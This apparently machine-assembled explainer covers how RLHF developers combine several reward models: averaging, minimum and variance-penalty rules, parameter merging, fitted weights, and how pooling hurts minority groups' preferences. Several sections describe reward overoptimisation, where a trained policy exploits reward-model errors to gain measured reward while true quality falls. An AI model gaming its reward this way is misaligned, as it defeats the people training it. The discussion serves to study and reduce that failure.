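# Combining several reward models: learned weights, simple averages and the worst-served group

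## Why there are several reward models, and who can lose when they are combined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fitting a language model to what people want. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A developer may have several reward models, but training requires one number per response, so the developer has to combine the scores, either with a simple average or with weights learned from data on people's preferences.

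People have different preferences, and any combined score predicts some people's choices better than others'. More preference data tends to improve prediction overall, but it may not help the people whose choices the score predicts worst. Learned weights may or may not protect those people better than an average does.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples of the task. People compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model, called the policy, to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started.

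The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The margin $m$ between two responses is the score of one minus the score of the other, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

A margin of 0 means a coin flip. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12.

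To fit the reward model, developers choose its parameters so as to minimise the log loss over $N$ comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the person preferred and $y^-$ the other one:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,\, y^+,\, y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the margin is 2 in the right direction and 2.13 if it is 2 in the wrong direction, so the sum penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Every comparison has the same weight in the sum, whoever made it.

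The loss depends only on the margins between scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, which matters when reward models are combined. Two reward models can agree on every comparison and still return very different scores.

The policy $\pi$ then solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

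Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers need this penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy optimised too far against it can gain measured reward while its true quality falls (overoptimisation).

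If the policy can take any form, the problem has an exact solution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives it. The solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a common factor. A margin of $m$ between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of the better-scored one over the other by $e^{m/\beta}$. For a margin of 2, this factor is about 7 with $\beta = 1$ and about 55 with $\beta = 0.5$.

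### Copies, qualities and groups of people

The pool is the set of reward models that a developer wants to combine. Its members may be copies that differ by chance, models of different qualities such as truthfulness and brevity, or models of different groups' preferences. Suppose two reward models compare the same two responses and return margins of +3 and −1. Equal weights, meaning the simple average once the scores are on one scale, give +1, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a predicted preference of 73% for the first response. The arithmetic is the same for all three kinds of pool, but the meaning of the +1 depends on which kind it is.

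Copies arise when a developer trains the same reward model several times on the same data. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes a method in which each copy starts with a different random final layer, and a coin flip decides for each copy whether a given comparison counts double or not at all. Copies can give different scores even without such resampling. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings on one dataset and got widely varying scores for a plain factual answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread could come from the harmless constant that the loss leaves open. But *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that margins, in which any constant cancels, also differ across ten independently trained models.

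Copies disagree because each estimates the same preferences with a different error, so +3 and −1 are two noisy estimates of the same margin. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging two copies halves the error variance, and averaging ten reduces it to a tenth. Averaging therefore reduces the errors that the copies do not share.

Two reward models that measure different qualities can both be exactly right and still disagree. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a simple example in which the rewards are written as rules, so they have no estimation error. The helpfulness reward is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. A conciseness reward favors shorter responses, and the linear baseline gives both equal weight. If the conciseness reward were 1 minus the number of words divided by 150, the average would be one half for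 every response of up to 150 words, and the policy would learn nothing about length within that range.

When qualities conflict, the weights determine how much of one makup for a loss in another. If the +3 is for truthfulness and the −1 for brevity, averaging them to +1 counts a point of truthfulness the same as a point of brevity, though perhaps nobody chose that ratio. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains one Bradley-Terry reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then varies the weight between them. The choice of weights can matter a good deal. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a language model trained on rewards for factuality and relevance won 54.4% of comparisons against its starting model. With a heavily weighted reward for detail added, it made 88% more factual claims than the starting model, but its win rate dropped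 to 45.7%.

The remaining kind of pool has one reward model per group of people. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds country-specific reward models using preference pairs from seven countries in PRISM, a dataset of controversial conversations between language models and users in many countries. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) gives each country in a set of international opinion surveys its own preference predictor and compares several ways of combining the resulting rewards, including the average, minimum and maximum.

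Now suppose the +3 comes from one country and the −1 from another. The average of +1 trains the policy towards a response that people in the second country reject. Better measurement would not help them, because both scores are accurate and the two countries' interests conflict. Srewa and colleagues warn that averaging may mask what a particular group needs. Averaging also involves two choices that have little to do with prediction. Each country gets equal weight whatever its population, and a strong preference in one country can outweigh a mild one in another.

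In a real pool, reward models from two developers may differ all at once by chance, in the qualities their annotators were told to look for, and in who the annotators were. A margin of −1 is not enough to tell which of these differences produced it.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A group here is a set of people who share preferences that differ from those of others, whether or not the data record who belongs to it. Its group share is the fraction of the preference data that comes from it, which can differ from its share of the population. For example, a country with 10% of a chatbot's users may supply 1% of the comparisons.

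A reward model predicts a comparison correctly if it gives the higher score to the response that the person preferred. Its average accuracy is the fraction of held-out comparisons (those not used to fit it) that it predicts correctly. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.00% for a reward model fitted to pooled PRISM data and tested on 5,402 comparisons by 278 people who were not in the fitting data. That average could mean 64% accuracy for everybody, or 70% for a group with four fifths of the comparisons and 40% for the rest.

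Worst-group accuracy separates these cases. It is the accuracy for the group where accuracy is lowest, as *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) defines it for classifiers in general. With $s_g$ for the share of group $g$ in the held-out data and $a_g$ for the accuracy on that group,

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g s_g a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g.$$

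A reward model can have acceptable overall accuracy and still predict the preferences of small groups badly. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) assigned simulated users to five types of preference, with shares of 60%, 25%, 5%, 5% and 5%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 71.67% of comparisons correctly overall, with 78.76% for the two large types and 31.47% for the three small ones together. Random guessing would have been more accurate for the small types, because the reward model had learned preferences that were often the opposite of theirs.

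Zhao and colleagues also tried two remedies. One gives minority comparisons more weight in the loss, and the other adds a penalty meant to reduce disparities between users. A developer choosing by average accuracy would pick the penalty, which scores 77.50% against 75.83% for the extra weight. But the penalty is less accurate for the small types, at 69.13% against 72.73%. These figures pool the three small types, so accuracy for the worst of them may be lower still. The penalty has the higher average because the large types gain 2.60 points on 85% of the data, which outweighs the 3.60 points the small types lose on the other 15%.

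The smaller a group is, the less its losses affect the average. Under the formula, if the group's share is 15%, a one-point gain for everyone else cancels a loss of almost 6 points for the group. If its share is 5%, the same gain cancels a loss of 19 points.

### A single reward model already combines groups

Using only one reward model doesn't avoid the problem, because its training data come from many people who disagree, and fitting the model combines their conflicting preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the log loss on pooled data is smallest when the predicted probability equals the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by group share.

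Suppose 80% of comparisons come from a group that prefers response A to response B nine times in ten, and 20% from a group that prefers B nine times in ten. The pooled probability of preferring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, a margin of about +1.05, while the smaller group's own margin is about −2.20. The group shares act as weights even though nobody chose them. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the resulting mismatch between the pooled model and a group's preferences has a lower bound that rises as the group's share shrinks.

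They also measured the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, then training one reward model on data from both groups, mixed at several ratios. The last column of the table below is the model's average accuracy across the two groups, weighted by each group's share, assuming the held-out comparisons come in the same ratio as the users.

| Majority to minority | Minority share | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average by share |
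|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1 the average is about the same as at 1:1, but accuracy for the minority is 28 points lower. From 2:1 onwards, the average rises as the minority's accuracy falls, because there are fewer minority comparisons to get wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues report the unweighted mean of the two groups' accuracies, which shows the harm because it falls to 56.8% at 10:1.

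None of this requires a record of who belongs to which group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Even though the data don't include income, the reward model learns to score information about the grant down, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need it. The log loss accounts for which response a person picked but not for how much depended on the choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, pooled fitting ranks responses by the Borda rule, a voting method. Under this rule, a response ranks higher the more often a random person would prefer it to a random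 alternative.

Pooling annotators' preferences would only remove noise if annotators disagreed mostly by accident. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets labelled by people and found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters of taste or interpretation, such as verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Bradley-Terry reward models nonetheless predicted a clear winner on contested pairs, much as they did on pairs where annotators agreed. Differences of taste between individuals do not by themselves prove that there are stable groups, but they make it hard to dismiss the minority answer as a mistake.

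Datasets can also miss a group's preferences when the responses being compared are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study with 15,000 participants in five countries, found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. Comparing two responses from such models may therefore fail to reveal a group's distinct preference.

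Training the policy then amplifies the preference that the reward model has learned. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A reward model fitted to the pooled preferences scores the direct answer only 0.41 higher. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the direct answer by about 58, so a policy that began by giving each kind of answer half the time ends up giving the direct one 98% of the time.

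## Averaging the scores: putting them on one scale, and what an average can and cannot correct

To average the scores of several reward models, a developer first puts the scores on one scale, then chooses a rule for combining them, and then sets the rule's constant if it has one. The plain mean is the simplest rule and has no constant, but it still depends on the scaling step, because the scale of a reward model's scores acts as a weight.

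### Centring and scaling

The log loss leaves one constant per prompt undetermined, so one reward model may score the responses to a prompt at around 10 and another at around −3. This doesn't affect how the mean ranks the responses, because the constants cancel when one response's score is subtracted from another's. But a rule that takes the lowest score would almost always return the second model's score. For this reason, *Helping or Herding?* adds a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. A developer who has only the finished reward models can instead sample some responses to each prompt and subtract each model's mean score on them from that model's scores.

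Scale affects the mean. Suppose two reward models compare two responses and return margins of +4 and −2, where a positive margin favors the first response. The average is +1, so the first response wins. But if the first model's margins are typically about 4 in size and the second's about 1, then +4 is ordinary and −2 is unusually large. Dividing each margin by its model's typical size gives +1 and −2, which average to −0.5, so the second response wins.

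Equal weights therefore mean the average of centred and scaled scores,

$$\bar r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_k(x, y) - \mu_k(x)}{d_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of reward models, $\mu_k(x)$ is the mean score that model $k$ gives to sampled responses to prompt $x$, and $d_k$ is the typical spread of its scores, such as their standard deviation around that mean. The spread should come from the same prompts and responses for every model. A developer who skips the division gives each model a weight in proportion to its spread.

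Scaling also discards information. A Bradley-Terry margin is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other, so its size measures how much they agree. If 95% of people in one country prefer the first response and 60% of people in another prefer the second, the margins are +2.94 and −0.41. A country whose people usually agree with each other will have a reward model with large margins, and scaling removes the extra influence this gives them. Whether scaling should remove that influence depends on how people should be counted. Large margins can also be errors. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) warn in *WARM*, a paper on merging reward models, that reward models can return more extreme scores for responses unlike those in their training data.

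### The log-sigmoid transformation

Instead of dividing by a spread, a developer can convert each score into a probability. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference response $y^{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt and call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference. They then replace the score with

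$$u(x, y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y^{\text{ref}})\big),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost one for one with the score. Above it, $u$ flattens out towards zero. Raising a response from 4 below the reference to 2 below adds 1.89 to $u$, but raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds only 0.11.

Transforming the scores changes what the policy learns. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, although people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably cannot measure it. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01.

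Adding transformed scores multiplies probabilities. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the sum for helpfulness and harmlessness is the log probability that a response is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality with one that beats it 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The two responses have the same total raw score. The transformed sum favours the balanced response, whose probability of being good in both respects is 1.8 times as high, because a very high score on one quality can no longer make up for a poor score on the other.

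The reference value has to suit the prompt. If it is too low, most responses lie on the flat part of the curve, where improving them barely raises the transformed score, even when they are still poor. If it is too high, they all lie on the straight part, and the transformation only shifts every score by a constant. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the 85th percentile of their scores. Centring alone made no difference to the trained policy, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made the policy worse, since a score of zero means something different for every prompt.

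Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining scores for the two qualities: adding transformed scores, and taking a weighted sum of raw scores with the best helpfulness weight they found between 0.1 and 0.9. Adding transformed scores produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The gap was widest for policies that had moved far from the starting model, where training on raw scores led to overoptimisation. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the responses, so it may have shared some errors with the smaller reward models.

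The transformation still involves a choice of weights, because the references act as weights. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its scores flatten out sooner and shifts training towards the other. With one reward model per group of people, the same sum would favour responses that every group finds acceptable, but Wang and colleagues distinguish their goal of satisfying several qualities from that of reconciling people who disagree.

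### How much error an average removes

Once the scores are on one scale, the case for averaging copies rests on a short calculation. Let $e_k$ be the error in model $k$'s margin for some pair of responses. Suppose that each error has variance $s^2$ and that any two errors have correlation $c$, so that their covariance is $cs^2$. The variance of the average error sums $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances:

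$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k\right) = \frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\,c\,s^2}{K^2} = s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{K}\right).$$

With five models and $c = 0.2$, the variance is $s^2(0.2 + 0.16) = 0.36s^2$, so averaging removes almost two thirds of it. With $c = 0.8$, the variance is $s^2(0.8 + 0.04) = 0.84s^2$, so averaging removes only 16%. Adding models shrinks only the second term. Even the average of an unlimited number of models with $c = 0.8$ has an error variance of $0.8s^2$, which is worse than the $0.6s^2$ from averaging just two models with $c = 0.2$.

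The formula covers only random error. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, that bias passes through the average in full.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

A policy in training searches for responses that score highly, and some of these score highly only because a reward model is wrong about them. The mean gives such a response part of the undeserved credit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two more cautious rules. One takes the minimum of the scores. The other subtracts a multiple of their variance from the mean:

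$$r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Its effect depends on the units of the scores, because doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. A value of $\lambda$ tuned on one pool therefore carries over to another only if the scores have the same scale.

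The table applies the three rules to made-up scores from five reward models for three responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks A and B above C. The cautious rules rank C first but differ on A and B. In B, one model gives a suspiciously high score, which doesn't affect the minimum. In A, one model gives a low score to a response that the others score highly, and the minimum takes that low score. The variance penalty treats the two cases alike because it depends on how far the scores spread, not on whether the outlying score is high or low.

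Taking the minimum score can be too cautious, because a single mistaken low score is enough to give a good response a low combined score. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that this approach tends to produce mediocre performance everywhere and relies heavily on having the right set of reward models. They use a weighted sum of the objective under one trusted reward model and the lowest value of the objective under any model in the set. They find that lowest value for the policy as a whole, whereas Coste and colleagues take the lowest score separately for each response.

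### What the experiments on copies found

Measuring overoptimisation requires some standard of true quality. Following earlier work, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels. Each pool had five copies of a model that differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

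They used the pools for best-of-$n$ sampling, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and to train policies by reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest combined score is returned. A larger $n$ makes it more likely that this response scored well because of the reward models' errors.

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting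 policy performed noticeably worse.

The next table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the pool's response to a single reward model's when 25% of labels were flipped.

| Size of each reward model | Method | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
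| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The choice of rule made more difference in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move towards whatever responses the reward models overrate. With noisy labels, a policy trained on the mean drifted towards responses on which the five copies disagreed, and the variance among their scores grew about two and a half times. The variance grew by only about 20% when the researchers penalised it.

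All the labels in this experiment came from one gold model, and some were flipped at random, so there was one true preference to recover. Human preference data also have systematic biases. *Helping or Herding?*, from the same year, used human comparisons for two of its three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

Its main experiment varied how much the copies had in common. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch on general text, using a different random seed for each. They then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pool could contain five reward models with the same pretraining or five with different pretraining.

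The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the largest size on a summarisation task, they averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models with the same pretraining. This gap is consistent with the idea that models with less in common can have less correlated errors, which the variance formula requires for averaging to help more.

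The more varied pool also gave better results. With 64 summaries to choose from, the one picked by a single reward model beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time on average. Using the mean of five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using the mean of five with separate pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Changing the rule for combining scores mattered less. With separate pretraining, the minimum gave 88.3% and the mean minus one standard deviation gave 89.5%. These more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models.

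Some errors remained even in the varied pool. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers formatted as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so neither averaging nor a penalty on disagreement could prevent them. Copies disagree most about responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data. Far from those data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement there is weak evidence that they are right.

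### Averaging parameters

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. Some designs need less because the models share most of the network. A short survey in *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions one design that puts several final layers on a common base, and another that gives each model its own small set of added parameters. The second kind resisted overoptimisation better in a direct comparison.

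WARM, the method of Ramé and colleagues, merges the pool into one model by averaging the reward models' parameters rather than their scores. If $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ are the parameters of $M$ reward models, the merged model has parameters $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \phi_i$ and takes as much compute to run as any one of them. This works because all the models start from the same pretrained network and their parameters stay close enough together that the points between them are also good models. For most pairs of neural networks, averaging the parameters would produce a useless model. A developer therefore cannot use this method to merge models that were pretrained separately, although *Helping or Herding?* found that such models made the best pool.

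Ramé and colleagues compare averaging scores with averaging parameters in a simplified model of training, where each run learns to use a certain feature of the text with probability $p$. With many runs, averaging the scores gives the feature a strength proportional to $p$, and averaging the parameters gives it a strength proportional to $p^2$. Averaging parameters instead of scores therefore reduces the strength of a feature that 90% of runs learn from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of a feature that 20% learn from 0.2 to 0.04. Features that only some runs learn often serve to memorise mislabelled examples. When the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the model with averaged parameters fit the swapped labels less closely than averaged scores did.

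On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by a language model of the kind that had labelled the training data. WARM also did better than averaging scores, but to save computing resources the researchers averaged the scores of only two models, while they merged up to ten for WARM.

An error that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full strength under both kinds of average. Averaging parameters could also hurt a small group. If only some runs learn the features that predict the group's choices, the squared probability would suppress those features along with the noise. The experiments cannot show whether this happens, because one language model supplied all the preferences.

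### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single problem. They treat the true reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution $p$. For a pool of $K$ models, $p$ can give each of the $K$ scores a probability of $1/K$. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but must pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$. The adversary's best choice shifts probability towards the low scores, multiplying the probability of each score $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ up to a common factor. The resulting value is

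$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\right).$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can barely move and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty for moving vanishes and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

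Choosing a rule means making an assumption about the reward models' errors. The mean is suitable when a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The minimum suits a developer who thinks the reward models could be wrong by any amount. The variance penalty suits scores that spread roughly evenly around their mean.

The made-up scores above show what happens when they don't. With $\beta = 1$, the matching penalty is $\lambda = 0.5$, which gave both A and B a value of 0. The exact formula gives −0.42 for A, where one model's score is far below the rest, and 1.22 for B, where one is far above. With $\beta = 0.25$, the variance penalty gives A a value of −6, although its lowest score is −2. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the pool's own scores could justify a value below the minimum.

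Hahami and colleagues suggest using the policy's own KL coefficient as $\beta$, so that no constant needs tuning. But in the earlier experiments, Coste and colleagues combined $\lambda = 0.5$ with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives $\lambda = 50$. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal, and that a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated reward models. Five models also give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, so it clarifies what each rule assumes but doesn't show which one trains the best policy.

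Caution is warranted because training pushes the policy toward the reward models' mistakes. Uncertainty alone does not justify it. The same paper uses a Bayesian argument with no adversary to derive a second formula, which has the signs reversed and raises the value of uncertain responses.

### One vote per reward model

All of this assumes that the reward models estimate the same preferences. In the earlier example, two opposed groups supply 80% and 20% of the comparisons, and the pooled data give a margin of +1.05, while the smaller group's own margin is −2.20. Five copies trained on those data will scatter around +1.05, and averaging them gives a result closer to +1.05. For the smaller group, every copy is off by about 3.25 in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the error. The minimum and the variance penalty don't help either, because they respond to disagreement between the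 copies, and all the copies share this error.

An average can reflect the smaller group's preferences only if at least one model in the pool does. Each model counts equally, so a group's influence depends on how many models reflect its preferences. Suppose one model reflects a larger group and returns a margin of +1, and another reflects a smaller group and returns −2. The average is −0.5, which favours the smaller group's response. If the developer adds three more copies of the first model to reduce its noise, the average becomes (4 − 2)/5 = +0.4, which favours the larger group's response, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

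Averaging the copies with each other first, and then averaging the two results, restores the −0.5. But the developer has to know which models are near-copies, and that is hard to tell when reward models from different sources share training data or a pretrained network.

When the reward models represent different groups, the cautious rules also change their meaning. The variance penalty lowers the score of any response the groups disagree about, as if their disagreement were measurement error. The minimum becomes the score of the least satisfied group, if each group has its own model. Weights fitted to preference data can at least correct for duplicate models, because the fit can divide one model's weight among its copies.

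## Fitting the weights to preference data, and whether this beats an average

Fitting the weights means finding the ones that best predict the choices people made. The reward models' own parameters stay frozen, so the fit only has to find one weight per model.

### Logistic regression on the margins

The developer needs to fit the weights to comparisons that no model in the pool has trained on. A reward model that has memorised its training comparisons predicts them almost perfectly, so fitting the weights to them would give it more weight than its accuracy on new prompts justifies. The developer sets aside some of the new comparisons for testing, keeping all the comparisons for any one prompt on the same side of the split. Every model in the pool then scores both responses in each remaining comparison.

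Let $m_{ik}$ be model $k$'s margin in comparison $i$, taken as the score of the response the person preferred minus the score of the other one. The fitted weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ minimise

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(M_i), \qquad M_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k m_{ik}.$$

This is the same log loss that developers use to train a reward model, but with $K$ weights to fit instead of billions of parameters. Minimizing it is logistic regression, with no constant term because the prediction should not depend on which response comes first.

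The slope of the loss shows how the fit works. The downward push on the loss from raising $w_k$ is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - \sigma(M_i)\big)\, m_{ik}.$$

A comparison pushes $w_k$ by 0.05 times model $k$'s margin if the current weights give the preferred response a probability of 95%, and by 0.8 times the margin if they give it 20%. Models that are right where the combined score is wrong therefore gain weight, and the fit stops when the pushes cancel out. As when training a reward model, a group that supplies few comparisons has little influence on the result.

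The scale of each reward model's scores matters less with fitted weights than with a simple average. If a developer doubles all of one model's scores, that model's fitted weight halves and the combined score stays the same. The overall size of the weights still matters in policy training, because doubling them all changes the trained policy in the same way as halving the KL coefficient $\beta$.

The fit can select equal weights, so on the data used for fitting, the fitted weights always have a log loss at least as low as the simple average's. Only comparisons left out of the fit can show whether they predict preferences better. A fair test also multiplies the average by a single fitted constant. Otherwise, it counts any improvement that comes only from rescaling the reward as an advantage of the fitted weights.

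### Why correlated scores make the weights unstable

Suppose two reward models have margins with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If logistic regression fits the weights to 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.08 for their sum but about 0.44 for their difference. One sample could easily give weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the next 0.3 and 0.7. If the margins were uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.10.

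The sum of the two weights is easy to estimate because the models agree on most comparisons, where any split of the weight between them gives nearly the same prediction. Only the few comparisons on which they disagree help determine the split, so a poor split does little harm on new comparisons of the same kind. It can do more harm in policy training, which may move the policy towards responses on which the models disagree, as happened with the copies in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

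Correlation between errors can also make one of the best weights negative. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that the best weights for two unbiased forecasts both lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation between their errors is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, that limit is 0.67. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are about 1.24 and −0.24, because the worse forecast is most useful for estimating the better one's error. A negative weight may improve prediction, but it is risky in a reward. If a model that scores harmlessness had a negative weight, training would favour responses that it rates as harmful.

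A developer can rule this out by requiring every weight to be zero or more. The instability calls for something else, such as a penalty on differences between the weights:

$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_k - \bar w)^2,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the plain fit. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards equality, and at the extreme the result is the simple average with one fitted multiplier. Like a simple average, the penalty requires scores on one scale.

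Shrinkage has the most effect where the data provide little information about the weights. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, a penalty of $\lambda = 5$ roughly halves the fitted difference between the two weights. With uncorrelated margins, the same penalty removes only about 4% of the difference. More data also weaken the effect, and with 10,000 comparisons and a correlation of 0.95, the penalty removes about 9%. The developer can choose $\lambda$ by holding back part of the fitting data and keeping the value whose fitted weights best predict the held-back part.

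### One curve per judge, or a small neural network

With a weighted sum, a one-point rise in a score counts the same wherever it starts. But going from false to mostly true may matter more to people than going from mostly true to flawless. A generalised additive model allows for this by replacing each weight with a curve:

$$f(s_1, \dots, s_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(s_k).$$

Each $g_k$ is a smooth function of one score. It can rise steeply and then level off, much like the log-sigmoid transformation, but its shape comes from the data, so nobody has to choose a reference response. Because each curve uses only one score, the value of clarity cannot depend on whether the answer is true. A small neural network that takes all the scores as input can learn such interactions, but it has more parameters and is harder to interpret.

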